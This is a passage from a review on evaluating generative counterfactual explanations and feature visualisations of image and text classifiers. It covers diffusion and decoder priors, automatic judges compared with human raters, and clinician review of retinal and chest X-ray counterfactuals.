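Menadjiev and colleagues warn that a more powerful generator can raise measured faithfulness while blurring the contrast between the two kinds of removal. Their results support only part of this, because faithfulness rises with the spliced replacement but falls with the generated one. Someone who reported only the spliced score would still choose the diffusion model, although the Gaussian process located the planted patterns best. The diffusion model ran with far less computation than the other two, which may have worsened its results.

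Comparisons between methods have the same weakness. On artificial data, Menadjiev and colleagues' method scored 0.872 with generated replacements and −0.184 with spliced ones. Integrated gradients, an older method that doesn't use a generator, scored −0.288 with generated replacements and 0.568 with spliced ones. Each method did well when the test removed parts in a way that suited it, much as SCE had an advantage when a test used a second imitation of the classifier. On real heartbeat data, eight of the twelve competing methods scored higher than Menadjiev and colleagues' method with spliced replacements, which contradicts their claim that it wins on real data even when the test suits its competitors.

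They also tested directly how well the Gaussian process describes the data. It fitted real heartbeats better than artificial recordings, although its large lead on artificial recordings depends on using it to fill the gaps. Its uncertainty estimates were very inaccurate even where its explanations scored best. A high faithfulness score is therefore weak evidence that the generator is a good model of the data.

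Ding, Vasa and colleagues (2026) swapped image editors in *EDCT-Bench*, which tests written explanations by AI models that answer questions about pictures. If a model's explanation is that it recognised a racket by its strings, an image editor replaces the strings with a solid surface, and the researchers ask the question again. The model passes if its new answer and explanation fit the edited image.

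For one of these models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, they compared two editors. The average score was 0.61 with one and 0.60 with the other. When a different AI model chose the edits and judged the answers, the scores were 0.53 and 0.54. The average therefore depended much less on the editor than on the model that chose the edits and judged the answers, but the two editors may still have made different unwanted changes to individual pictures.

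### Testing each change separately

A swap can show that a generator added something, but not what it added. To find out, a researcher could ask people to record every difference between the original and the edit, then test each one separately. The StylEx participants named only the most prominent change, which wouldn't be enough.

Suppose the edit has turned a green pear into a round red apple, so the recorded differences are colour and shape. The classifier might use only colour, accept anything that is red or round, or require both. Testing the two intermediate fruits distinguishes these cases:

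| Fruit | Uses only colour | Accepts red or round | Requires red and round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green pear | Pear | Pear | Pear |
| Red pear | Apple | Apple | Pear |
| Round green fruit | Pear | Apple | Pear |
| Round red fruit | Apple | Apple | Apple |

The three classifiers agree with each other on both the original and the full edit. Making one change at a time to the original would wrongly suggest that the classifier in the last column uses neither feature. Starting from the full edit and undoing one change at a time would wrongly suggest the same about the classifier that accepts red or round, so the researcher needs to run both tests.

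Ding and colleagues allow for this kind of redundancy when they judge answers. If a model recognises a car by its headlights, tyres and windscreen, it may still recognise the car after the headlights are removed. They therefore don't count an unchanged answer as a failure if the remaining evidence supports it and the new explanation no longer relies on the headlights.

Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since five differences already give 32 images. Shapley values summarise the combinations by averaging the effect of adding a feature over all possible orders of adding the features. Menadjiev and colleagues use a version that keeps related features together. In the fruit table, colour has a value of 1 and shape a value of 0 for the classifier that uses only colour. Both features have a value of 0.5 for each of the other two classifiers, so the values don't distinguish a classifier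 for which either feature is enough from one that needs both.

Menadjiev and colleagues also changed a single feature for a classifier that detects thickened heart muscle from a recording of the heartbeat and the patient's age and sex. Replacing only the age with the median for a reference group changed the log-odds by 1.15 on average, close to the 1.27 that the averaged combinations assigned to age. Age mattered more than any part of the heartbeat in 25 of 40 cases. An explanation that only generated new heartbeats could not have shown this, because age is not in the recording.

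A researcher can change a number such as age exactly, but making a pear rounder while leaving everything else alone usually requires an image editor, which may add changes of its own. Ding and colleagues check for these by outlining the edited object and comparing the original and edited images inside and outside the outline. They accept an edit if more than 10% of the area inside and less than 30% of the area outside has changed, and discard it if it fails this test twice.

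That rule excludes edits that affect most of the picture, but it still allows over a quarter of the background to change. It also can't separate changes that happen in the same place, such as a pear becoming both redder and rounder. In one of their examples, the editor replaces a grey car with a red bicycle that a person is holding upright. This counts as a single edit, although it changes the vehicle's type and colour and adds a person. Programs that draw images, such as Two4Two, can avoid the problem because they control each attribute separately.

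People can record only the differences they see, so a researcher should also apply all the recorded changes together and compare their effect on the classifier's score with that of the full edit. If the full edit raises the score by 2 but the recorded changes raise it by only 1.2, something unrecorded, perhaps an adversarial pattern, may account for the other 0.8. Menadjiev and colleagues calculate a similar remainder, the difference between the classifier's outputs for the original recording and for a version rebuilt from the named features.

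### Weakening or removing the generator

Another approach is to rely less on a separate generator. This is easiest with robust classifiers, because their gradients more often lead to visible changes and the search depends less on a prior. But the explanation is then about the robust classifier, which may use different features from the ordinary classifier that someone wants to understand.

A robust classifier can also produce misleading visualisations. Geirhos and colleagues manipulated a robust ResNet50 by adding silent units, which are inactive for photographs but switch on at the unusually high activations that a search produces. Nearly all the visualisations in the altered layer then looked the same. The manipulation was slightly harder than with an ordinary network because some photographs excited a unit more strongly than its visualisation did. The researchers therefore had to lower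 the threshold for switching on the silent units, and the network's accuracy fell from 63.92% to 63.78%. The overlap in activations suggests that robust networks process visualisations somewhat more like photographs than ordinary networks do.

Some diffusion methods use gradients from a second, robust classifier to explain an ordinary one. The older method in the DiG-IN comparison did this. Following the ordinary classifier's gradient often produces invisible patterns, while following the robust classifier's gradient produces something recognisable. One way to combine them is to follow the robust gradient as long as it stays within a fixed angle of the ordinary one.

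Suppose the limit is 30 degrees and the angle between the two gradients is larger. A combined step of length 1 then moves cos 30° = 0.87 along the ordinary classifier's gradient and sin 30° = 0.5 at a right angle to it. For small steps, the movement at a right angle doesn't change the ordinary classifier's score, so this part of the edit comes entirely from the robust classifier.

If the ordinary classifier uses only redness and the robust one uses redness and roundness equally, their gradients are 45 degrees apart. Each step then adds 0.58 units of roundness for every unit of redness. The diffusion model may add more roundness because red fruit is usually round. A viewer of the finished picture can't tell which of the three networks made the fruit rounder. Repeating the edit without the robust classifier, and then with a random network in place of the ordinary one, would help separate their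 contributions.

Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Looking in the Mirror*, try to tie the edit more closely to the classifier being explained. Many methods use a separate encoder to turn an image into a code, but theirs uses the list of features z that the classifier computes just before its decision. For two classes, the decision depends on a score w·z + b, which is positive for one class and negative for the other. The boundary where the score is zero acts as a mirror, and the method moves the features straight towards it and through it:

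z_k = z − 2k (w·z + b) w / |w|²

At k = 0.5 the features lie on the boundary, and at k = 1 they are the mirror image of the original features across it. The new score is (1 − 2k) times the old one, so if the classifier was 90% confident in one class, at k = 1 it is 90% confident in the other. Intermediate values of k give a gradual transition that a user can watch as an animation.

This calculation involves only the classifier, but turning the features back into an image requires a decoder. An ordinary classifier can't be run backwards like the invertible network in the Two4Two study, so Chowdhury and colleagues train a decoder much as one trains a GAN. If the classifier's features record colour but not shape, the decoder fills in the shape based on its training data, so it will make red fruit round. The method therefore needs no separate encoder, but its images still depend on the decoder's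 prior.

Chowdhury and colleagues first tried to keep the edited image close to the original by penalising the difference between their pixels. The decoder then changed the decision by adding noise too faint to see, so they replaced the penalty with a rule based on real images of the new class. If the edited features are twice as far from a real image's features as from the original's, the edited picture should also be about twice as far from the real image as from the original. This discourages invisible edits. However, distances between pictures also depend on backgrounds and other details that the classifier may ignore, so the rule could encourage extra changes.

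Zhou and colleagues keep the generator but give it a precisely defined role. They don't look for the single image that excites a unit most. Let p(x) be the probability of an image among natural images and s(x) the unit's response to it. They look for a new distribution q that stays as close as possible to p, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, while the average response reaches a chosen level. The solution is

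q(x) = p(x) exp(β s(x)) / Z(β)

where β sets the influence of the unit and Z(β) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Images that excite the unit become more likely, but natural ones keep their advantage over unnatural ones. In practice, a diffusion model stands in for p, and the unit's response guides it as it generates images.

The usual alternative keeps only images whose response exceeds a threshold. Zhou and colleagues prove that, for the same average response, their distribution is always at least as close to natural images as the thresholded one. In a two-dimensional simulation, their distribution's distance from the original was 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.42 for the thresholded distribution.

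This makes the images as natural as possible for a given response, but it doesn't show which of their features caused the response. Any image that is impossible under p is also impossible under q, so features the diffusion model cannot draw will still be missing. In the fruit illustration, a unit that responds only to redness still gives samples that are rounder than average. With β at 2, they are redder by 2 and rounder by 1.6 on average. But about one in 18 is less round than average, so viewers who see a large set of samples have some chance of noticing that the shape can vary.

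### The dispute over plausibility

These methods differ partly because researchers disagree about how natural an explanation should look. Altmeyer (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourse for Trustworthy AI*, argues that it is misguided to put plausibility above everything else. A natural-looking explanation can make an untrustworthy classifier seem trustworthy. If a classifier responds to meaningless static, then a counterfactual full of static is correct, and it gives the user a good reason to distrust the classifier. A generator that turns the static into a convincing apple hides that reason from the user.

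The case for a prior is that people can't learn much from images that look like noise. Zhou and colleagues argue that searching only for a strong response can lead to such images. However, by faithfulness they mean that the images excite the unit strongly, and an adversarial example can do that too. Chowdhury and colleagues provide more telling evidence, because they wanted above all to follow the classifier's own features and boundaries, yet still needed training on real images to stop the decoder from changing the decision with invisible noise.

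The two sides are closer than they appear. Altmeyer values plausibility but ranks it below faithfulness, while Zhou and colleagues look for a balance between the two. They disagree about what to give up when an explanation can't have both, and that choice should depend on what the explanation is for. Someone deciding whether to rely on a classifier needs to see the static. Someone who already knows the classifier is sensitive to static, and wants to know which visible features it also uses, needs an explanation made with a prior.

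Showing explanations with a strong and a weak prior side by side would serve both users and reveal the static as the prior weakened, but it wouldn't catch every error. The roundness in the linear fruit example stays in the picture however weak the prior is, so finding that error requires a different generator or a test of the shape alone.

Altmeyer also proposes changing the classifier instead of the picture. His method generates explanations that are as faithful as possible and uses them in training, so that the classifier's explanations become plausible. If this works, the prior is no longer needed to cover up implausible features, because the classifier itself relies on features that make sense to people. This is promising for developers, but an outside auditor who receives a finished classifier cannot retrain it and still has to work out which parts of an explanation came from the generator.

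## Whether automatic judges agree with people

The 2023 comparison of nine networks cost at least $12,000 and covered only 767 units. It would be too expensive to pay people to judge every unit of every network, or every edited text a new method produces. Researchers have therefore tried to replace the participants with programs, and some have measured how well the programs' answers match people's.

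### A program that takes the participants' test

Zimmermann and colleagues released the participants' answers from that comparison. They also tried to predict people's scores from the pattern of a unit's activations, such as how sparse it was, but found no meaningful relation.

Later attempts give the program the same task as the participants, choosing which of two photographs excites a unit more. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, had their program choose whichever photograph was closer, as measured by the image-similarity metric LPIPS, to one of nine reference images that strongly excite the unit. It matched people's choices well only in the early layers of a ResNet50, where the AUC reached 0.71 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect agreement).

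Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced LPIPS with DreamSim, a newer measure whose developers had tuned it to match people's judgements of similarity. Let q₊ be the photograph that excites the unit more and q₋ the other one. The program then works as follows:

1. Compare each photograph q with nine strongly exciting reference images and nine weakly exciting ones.
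2. Average the similarities to each set, and subtract the weak average from the strong one. Call the result Δ(q).
3. Calculate the probability of a right choice, p = σ((Δ(q₊) − Δ(q₋)) / α), where σ converts any number into a probability and α is 0.16.
4. Average p over 20 such tasks. This average is the unit's Machine Interpretability Score.

If Δ is 0.2 for the right photograph and −0.1 for the wrong one, p is about 0.87. This calculation divides by α, although the paper's formula multiplies by it. DreamSim's similarities lie between −1 and 1, so if we multiplied, no score could exceed 0.65, yet the paper reports scores of 0.99. The researchers chose α using people's answers for 5% of the units and fitted nothing else to those answers.

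### How closely it matches people

| Scores compared | Reference images | Sample | Pearson correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network averages | Photographs | Nine networks in 14 experimental conditions | 0.98 |
| Single units | Photographs | 767 units | 0.80 |
| Single units chosen for extreme scores | Photographs | New units of two networks, 236 participants | 0.85 |
| Network averages | Feature visualisations | Networks from the 2023 comparison | 0.95 |

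The correlation of 0.80 for single units is close to the best possible. Each human score comes from only about 30 answers, and Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that the resulting noise would limit even an ideal program to a correlation of about 0.82.

The third row is a stricter test because the program made its predictions before people gave their answers. The researchers selected the 42 untested units with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest, from GoogLeNet (another name for Inception V1) and ResNet-50. People found the first group easiest and the second hardest, as predicted. But leaving out the units in between tends to raise a correlation, so the 0.85 doesn't show that the program is more accurate than the 0.80 suggests.

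The correlation for network averages is even higher, at 0.98, but it doesn't show that a measure agrees with people about single units. When the researchers replaced DreamSim with LPIPS, the correlation stayed at 0.98 for networks but fell to about 0.5 for single units. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) also reports that how well a measure agrees with people about which concepts are similar depends on the network used to compute it.

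This weakens the evidence for generated inputs, because Zimmermann and colleagues tested the program on feature visualisations only at the level of network averages. The result shows that the program can identify which networks have visualisations that help people more, but leaves open whether it can identify which individual visualisations help or mislead them. The validation for single units used natural photographs both as references and as the images to choose between.

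### Scores for 835 networks

Zimmermann and colleagues needed no human participants, so they could score more than 70 million units in 835 networks. They estimate that this took about 1,000 hours on a graphics processor and that the same experiment with people would have cost over a billion dollars. They again used photographs as references, so the results don't show how useful visualisations of these networks would be.

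The average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet scored highest. Networks that classified ImageNet better tended to score lower (correlation −0.54). This result is more pessimistic than the 2023 finding that larger networks are no easier to understand, but it relies on a program that researchers had checked against people on only nine networks.

The score also unexpectedly rose to about 0.93 after a ResNet-50's first pass through the training images and then declined as accuracy improved. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that the network first learns simple detectors of colours and shapes, then replaces them with more complex ones. Even before training, its units scored above chance, apparently because many depend strongly on colour. A high score therefore doesn't mean that a unit has learned anything useful.

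People may be able to understand some features even when the images that excite them look very different from each other. Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, visualised features inside the image generator Stable Diffusion. One visualisation showed strokes running from the top left to the bottom right. The existing images that excited this feature shared the diagonal arrangement but no object or texture. A program that compares images by overall similarity might give this feature a low score, although a person who had seen the visualisation might recognise the diagonal in other images. Szokalski and Modrzejewski judged their results by eye because, in their view, there is still no accepted measure of whether people can interpret a visualisation.

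Zimmermann and colleagues also warn about the opposite error. Networks trained to score well on the measure might do so and still be hard for people to understand.

### Language models as judges of rewritten texts

For text, language models can both write the counterfactual and judge it. FIZLE, for example, prompts a language model to find the important words in a negative film review, then rewrite the review as a positive one using those words as a guide. A second model, the judge, labels the new text. The label flip rate is the share of texts whose label has changed.

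Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested whether such judges agree with people in *Truth or Twist?*. They used FIZLE and one other method with five generator models, three datasets and 15 judge models. The datasets contained news articles sorted by topic, film reviews, and pairs of sentences in which the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Ninety native English speakers labelled counterfactuals of 45 texts from each dataset for each generator and method. At least two people labelled each counterfactual.

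The table gives the label flip rates for texts that Qwen2.5-7B wrote with FIZLE, calculated from the differences that Wang and colleagues report.

| Judge | News topics | Film reviews | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80% | 62% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, the generator itself | 60% | 86% | 56% |
| Phi4-14B, independent and not fine-tuned | 61% | 86% | 65% |
| Mistral-Large, independent and not fine-tuned | 31% | 84% | 62% |
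| BERT, independent and fine-tuned on the dataset | 35% | 85% | 66% |

(The paper describes each difference as the judge's rate minus the people's, but this would put some judges above 100%, so the table assumes the reverse.)

The judges counted too few changed labels in the news articles and sentence pairs but too many in the film reviews, so adding a fixed number of points to a judge's results wouldn't correct them.

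Wang and colleagues counted how often each kind of judge came closest to people and how often it came furthest from them. Independent models without fine-tuning did best, coming closest 2.17 times as often as furthest. For independent models fine-tuned on the dataset, the ratio was only 0.54, even though these models were generally the most accurate at labelling the original texts. But an independent model won't necessarily agree with people, as Mistral-Large's result on the news articles shows. Even the best judges differed from people by an average of 22.78 percentage points, and Wang and colleagues conclude that people still need to check the labels.

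The human figures are also imperfect. A rate based on 45 texts has a margin of error of up to about 15 percentage points. People also found a changed label in every sentence pair they judged, for all five generators and both methods. This is surprising, since participants agreed only moderately across the study (Cohen's kappa of 0.55, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement).

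A more basic problem is that explanations have a different goal from the counterfactuals Wang and colleagues study. Those are meant as new training data, so the text's true label has to change. An explanation has to change the classifier's decision, which one can check exactly by running the classifier. Suppose a classifier labels any review that mentions a famous director as positive. Adding the director's name to a negative review changes the decision and reveals the fault, but people and a good language model would both still label the review negative. Like an oracle classifier for images, the judge would reject the edit because it doesn't make the same mistake as the classifier.

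### Fluency, plausibility and automatic scores

The workshop paper *Natural Language Counterfactual Explanations in Financial Text Classification* (Dobiczek, Altmeyer and Liem, 2025) compares automatic scores with people's ratings of how well counterfactuals read. The counterfactuals explain a classifier that labels sentences from the US central bank's monetary policy committee as favouring tighter policy, looser policy or neither. Three methods each rewrote 100 sentences, and native English speakers recruited online rated every result for fluency from 1 to 5, giving 1,500 ratings. Central bank employees rated fluency and plausibility for only five of the original sentences.

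One of the automatic scores was perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. Researchers often treat low perplexity as a sign of fluency.

| Method | Perplexity | Fluency, lay raters | Plausibility, experts | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPLM | 37 | 2.86 | 1.83 | 51% |
| Polyjuice | 91 | 3.40 | 2.45 | 34% |
| RELITC | 101 | 3.43 | 2.12 | 74% |

Perplexity ranks the methods in exactly the opposite order to the lay raters. Across individual texts, its correlation with their ratings was −0.06, which is indistinguishable from zero. The number of edits predicted ratings somewhat better. Texts with more edits got lower fluency ratings, with a correlation of −0.21 for lay raters and −0.56 for experts. None of the automatic scores correlated significantly with plausibility, but with so few expert ratings the study could easily have missed a moderate correlation.

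Lay raters seem to be adequate substitutes for experts in judging fluency, since their average ratings of the five sentences given to both groups differed from the experts' by at most 0.22 points. The lay raters weren't asked about plausibility, where technical knowledge matters more. The experts complained that RELITC used financial terms in ways that were wrong or contradicted the rest of the sentence.

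The experts found Polyjuice's texts the most plausible, but those texts changed the classifier's decision least often. Polyjuice doesn't use the classifier when it rewrites a sentence. A program that predicted the experts' plausibility ratings perfectly would therefore give the highest scores to the method with the weakest connection to the classifier.

*Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans* (2021) similarly found in psychophysical experiments that machine-calculated scores did not represent what matters to people.

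### Making human judgements cheaper

Another approach is to keep human judges but ask them fewer questions. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) does this for verbal descriptions of neurons, such as "lizard", rather than for generated images. Earlier studies had usually shown people the images that activate a neuron most and asked whether the description fitted them, which leaves open whether the neuron also responds to other lizards. Oikarinen and colleagues instead estimate the correlation between the neuron's activation and the presence of the described thing across all images in a collection.

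Asking three people about every image would cost around $600 per description, and a small random sample might contain no lizards. The researchers therefore use SigLIP, a network that matches images to text, to guess which images contain a lizard. They favour images where this guess and the neuron's activation are both far from their averages, since these affect the correlation most. When calculating the correlation, they give less weight to images that were more likely to be picked, which corrects for the uneven selection. This method, called importance sampling, cut the cost about 30-fold for the same accuracy.

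Careless answers are also a problem. In a test with five neurons, 300 images per neuron and nine raters per image, about 13% of the answers were wrong. Bayes' rule can allow for this. If π is the probability, before anyone answers, that an image contains a lizard, and two raters both say it does, the probability becomes

0.87²π / (0.87²π + 0.13²(1 − π))

With π at 0.01, the result is only 31%, because lizards are so rare that two mistaken answers are more likely than a real lizard. With π at 0.5, the same two answers give 98%.

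Setting π to 0.01 for every image worked about as well as a simple majority vote. Setting it to SigLIP's estimate for each image cut the number of ratings needed by a factor of about five. Most of that reduction therefore comes from adding SigLIP's estimates to people's answers.

Together, the two techniques lowered the estimated cost of the main study from $108,000 to $720. The study covered five ways of describing neurons, with 100 neurons from each of two networks. The table shows the average correlations for ResNet-50, one of the two networks.

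| Description method | SigLIP alone | People, with SigLIP's guess | People, with π = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.241 | 0.211 | 0.178 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.190 | 0.182 | 0.150 |
| INVERT | 0.187 | 0.164 | 0.126 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.153 | 0.166 | 0.158 |
| MAIA | 0.140 | 0.131 | 0.122 |

Oikarinen and colleagues say that the ranking stayed stable between SigLIP and people, and take this as support for using SigLIP alone. The ranking is stable for the vision transformer, but on ResNet-50, Describe-and-Dissect moves from fourth place to second when SigLIP's predictions are left out. Its lead over CLIP-Dissect is well within the margin of error, though. The middle column isn't an independent check on SigLIP because it already includes SigLIP's predictions.

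The winning method's lead seems real, because it came first on both networks even without SigLIP's guesses. Including them could have given it an unfair advantage, since it also learned its descriptions from SigLIP's labels.

### Testing a description by drawing it

Models can also write and test descriptions of a language model's features without people. One model describes a feature, and another uses the description to predict the feature's activity. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports that a redesign using open-source models made this procedure about 150 times cheaper.

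For image classifiers, Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, test a description by generating pictures of it. If the description is "polka dots", an image generator draws a set of polka-dot pictures, and the researchers compare the unit's response to them with its response to a control set of ordinary photographs. They calculate two scores:

AUC = share of all pairs of one generated picture and one photograph in which the picture excites the unit more

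MAD = (mean response to pictures − mean response to photographs) / standard deviation for photographs

They checked the procedure on 50 output units from each of four classifiers, for which the right description is the class name. The right names had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, and random names had one between 0.44 and 0.49. Generated pictures of a class also activated its unit about as strongly as photographs did. But these checks used ImageNet classes, such as "coffee mug", which are easy to draw.

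The generator has more difficulty with abstract descriptions such as "white areas" or "similar patterns". The description method MILAN often produces these, and its average AUC on hidden units ranged from 0.44 to 0.65. Kopf and colleagues think the generator's trouble with them probably contributed a lot to this result. A correct description can thus score poorly because the generator can't draw it. They reply that explanations should be understandable to people anyway, but people can understand "white areas". However, MILAN's descriptions may really be poor, since it also came last among the simple descriptions in Oikarinen and colleagues' automatic comparison, which used no image generator.

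The generator can also make a wrong description look right. Suppose a unit responds only to redness, and redness and roundness again have a correlation of 0.8. If someone describes the unit as detecting round fruit, the generator might draw fruit that is two standard deviations rounder than average, which will usually be redder too. The wrong description would have an AUC of about 0.91, compared with 0.98 for the correct description if its pictures were two standard deviations redder than average.

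Some newer methods also depend on a generator, as the test does. *LINE* (2026) generates images of possible concepts while searching for a description, much as CoSy does to evaluate one. If both generators tend to draw red apples, the same error could help a wrong description get chosen and then pass the test.

### What agreement with people proves

An automatic judge that agrees with people can reasonably replace them in estimating whether an explanation is readable, or how well people would do on a task like the one used to validate the judge. But it can also repeat their mistakes. If a classifier uses color, people who see a picture of a round red apple may still conclude that it uses shape. Shown a red pear and a green apple, they would then wrongly choose the green apple as the one that excites the "apple" unit more. A judge that imitates them perfectly would make the same choice, so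 it would agree with them completely even though both were wrong.

The Machine Interpretability Score is partly protected against this, because the unit's real activations determine which choice is right. The protection is weak for extreme photographs, because DreamSim can match two photographs of lawn mowers by their grass as easily as a participant can.

Making an automatic judge imitate people better can't make it show whether an explanation accurately reflects the model. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) distinguishes explanations that are useful to people from explanations that accurately reflect the model, and notes that useful ones can't reflect the model perfectly because people want an explanation to select only a few causes. Agreement with people is evidence about usefulness, but a researcher who wants to know whether a classifier uses shape still has to run the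 classifier.

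## Review by medical experts

Unlike most crowd workers, clinicians can tell a sign of disease from an image flaw in an edited photograph of a retina. But they know no more than anyone else about which features the classifier uses, so their judgement that an edit looks like disease is evidence about the classifier only if someone also tests the classifier.

### Adding and removing disease in retinal images

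Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes. In photographs of the back of the eye, it appears as small bleeds and deposits. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals*, Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to detect the disease, then generated counterfactuals that added it to healthy retinas or removed it from diseased ones.

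Their diffusion model switches from adding noise to removing it halfway through its noise schedule. According to the preprint, *Generating Realistic Counterfactuals for Retinal Fundus and OCT Images using Diffusion Models* (2023), each step of the removal also pushes the image in the direction

λ_c · g/|g| − λ_d · h/|h|

The vector g points towards the intended class and h points away from the original photograph, so the second term keeps the edit small. For g, the researchers used the gradient of a robust classifier, limited to within 30 degrees of the ordinary classifier's gradient. With λ_d at 0.5, the decision stayed the same for 1.4% of the edits that added disease and 14% of those that removed it. At 0.2, the model removed the lesions completely but also redrew the blood vessels. The researchers chose 0.5 partly by eye.

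Six ophthalmologists and four AI researchers, at least two of whom co-wrote the paper, then tried to spot the generated images. In each trial they had up to 20 seconds to tell one counterfactual from two real photographs, so guessing would be right 33% of the time. They were right 36.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 31.7% to 41.1%). The ophthalmologists spotted 90.4% of the fakes made by an older method.

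The preprint describes the new images as almost impossible to detect. The journal version changes this to "hard to detect", but its abstract still describes them as indistinguishable from real photographs. At the upper end of the interval, people would have recognised about one counterfactual in nine and guessed the rest. The photographs were also only 224 by 224 pixels, which may have concealed flaws that a clinician would see at full size.

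The journal version adds a test of whether the edits are medically meaningful. Five ophthalmologists judged whether 20 real and 20 generated photographs showed disease serious enough for a referral. They were right about 81% of the real photographs and 78% of the generated ones. The difference isn't significant, but with so few answers the true figure for generated images could be as low as about 64%. The researchers had also picked the 20 generated photographs from images that more than half of the earlier participants had mistaken for real.

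Even a perfect result would show only that the edits look like the intended class to an ophthalmologist. When the ordinary classifier alone guided the diffusion model, the added lesions were hardly noticeable, so the clear lesions that the experts judged depended heavily on the robust classifier, which is less accurate. The diffusion model removed lesions even with the ordinary classifier's weak guidance, so it may have done much of the removal by itself.

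Ophthalmologists have an advantage over lay judges because they know what should be in the picture. Bleeding into the gel that fills the eye is a sign of advanced retinopathy, but it never appeared in the counterfactuals. Ilanchezian and colleagues suggest that the classifier may not use this sign, and point out that the training data contained few examples of it. An expert can notice that a feature is missing without being able to tell which of these is the reason.

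The same difficulty arose with OCT scans, which show the layers of the retina in cross-section. Ophthalmologists detected the generated scans more often than chance in every class, and 66.7% of the time when the edit was meant to make a diseased retina look healthy. Such edits filled in holes in the tissue but didn't restore the retina's normal thickness. The researchers say the classifier may rely on texture and not on thickness. If so, the edits were faithful to the classifier in leaving the thickness alone, and a more realistic scan would have included a change that the classifier doesn't use.

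### Confidence in correct and false predictions

A doctor who uses a classifier needs to know when to disbelieve it. A useful explanation should therefore raise confidence in correct predictions and lower it in false ones. Cohen, Brooks and colleagues (2021), in *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift*, tested this with chest X-rays. They trained an autoencoder, with encoder E and decoder D, separately from the classifier f. To explain a prediction, they encode the X-ray as z = E(x), calculate a single gradient and move the code along it:

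z_λ = z + λ · ∂f(D(z))/∂z

Decoding z_λ for increasingly negative values of λ gives a short animation in which the features that raised the prediction gradually fade.

Two radiologists, with 2 and 12 years of experience, judged 240 X-rays in which the classifier had reported one of six findings. According to the labels, half of these reports were false. The radiologists saw each X-ray once with the animation and once with three heat maps, which mark the pixels that most influence the classifier. Each time, they rated their confidence in the prediction from 1 to 5. *The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023) breaks down the results by finding. The last row of the table can be calculated from the others because every finding had the same number of X-rays.

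| Finding | Change in confidence with the animation, correct predictions | Change in confidence with the animation, false predictions |
|---|---|---|
| All six | +0.15 | +0.04 |
| Mass | +0.25 | −0.15 |
| Atelectasis (collapse of part of a lung) | +0.23 | −0.03 |
| Average of the other four | about +0.1 | about +0.1 |

Overall, the radiologists' confidence rose significantly for correct predictions (p = 0.01) and did not change significantly for false ones (p = 0.57). But the difference between these two changes is the better measure of whether the animation helped them tell correct predictions from false ones. That difference is 0.11 points, with a margin of error of about 0.18 if we treat all the ratings as independent. For four of the six findings, confidence rose by about the same amount whether or not the classifier was right.

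Cohen and colleagues had expected lower ratings for false predictions and write that the results raise concerns about overconfidence, though some labels may have been wrong. The radiologists found the animations more intuitive than the heat maps and were more confident that the classifier was using the right feature. A realistic picture could therefore make a wrong prediction more convincing. The study doesn't show that this happened, but it gives little reason to think the animations prevented it.

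The explanations did help with one kind of error. The classifier sometimes mistook a port, a small device implanted under the skin to deliver drugs, for a mass. The animation shrank the port, so a radiologist could see at once that the classifier had reacted to it. This worked because the feature was visible and an expert could name it.

One radiologist also suspected that the classifier predicts pneumothorax, a collapsed lung with air around it, from the chest tube that doctors insert to treat it. The heat maps are consistent with this, since they overlapped by only 1% to 3% with the areas experts outlined. Cohen and colleagues think the X-rays may instead have been too small to show the edge of the lung. Testing the classifier on real X-rays of patients whose lung has recovered but who still have the tube would be a good way to find out.

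The animations also lacked some of the information the classifier used. When the autoencoder reproduced X-rays that showed a mass, without any edits, the classifier's average output for "mass" fell from 0.61 to 0.49.

### Separating biology from confounders

Experts can also suggest why a feature predicts a condition. In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2024) used StylEx to find the attributes that most affected eight medical predictions. A panel of machine-learning engineers, social scientists and clinicians then discussed each attribute. One ophthalmologist covered both kinds of eye photograph, and one radiologist covered the chest X-rays.

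| Images | Prediction | AUC | An attribute that raised the prediction | The panel's interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front of the eye | Cataract | 0.87 | Spokes in the lens | Known sign |
| Front of the eye | Low haemoglobin | 0.79 | Thicker eyeliner | Confounder |
| Front of the eye | Poor blood sugar control | 0.70 | Paler edge of the eyelid | Possibly a gland disease that is common in diabetes |
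| Retina | Smoking | 0.71 | Wider veins | Known association |
| Retina | High blood pressure | 0.78 | Narrower small arteries | Known association |
| Retina | Male sex | 0.94 | More visible vessels behind the retina | Contradicts earlier research, so perhaps specific to this dataset |
| Chest X-ray | Abnormality | 0.97 | Enlarged left side of the heart | Known sign |
| Chest X-ray | Black race | 0.96 | More conspicuous bones | Possibly bone density, for unknown reasons |

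The researchers intended to use only classifiers with an AUC of roughly 0.8 or more, but four of the eight fall below that, including two at about 0.7. Attributes from the weakest classifiers may not reveal much about the condition itself.

The panel compared each attribute with the medical literature and considered how the data had been collected, to separate biology from confounders. The researchers had also trained the classifiers to predict age and sex, so they could see whether an attribute also affected those predictions. Thicker eyeliner raised the predictions of both low haemoglobin and female sex. Since low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age, the panel concluded that the classifier had probably picked up a sign of sex and age.

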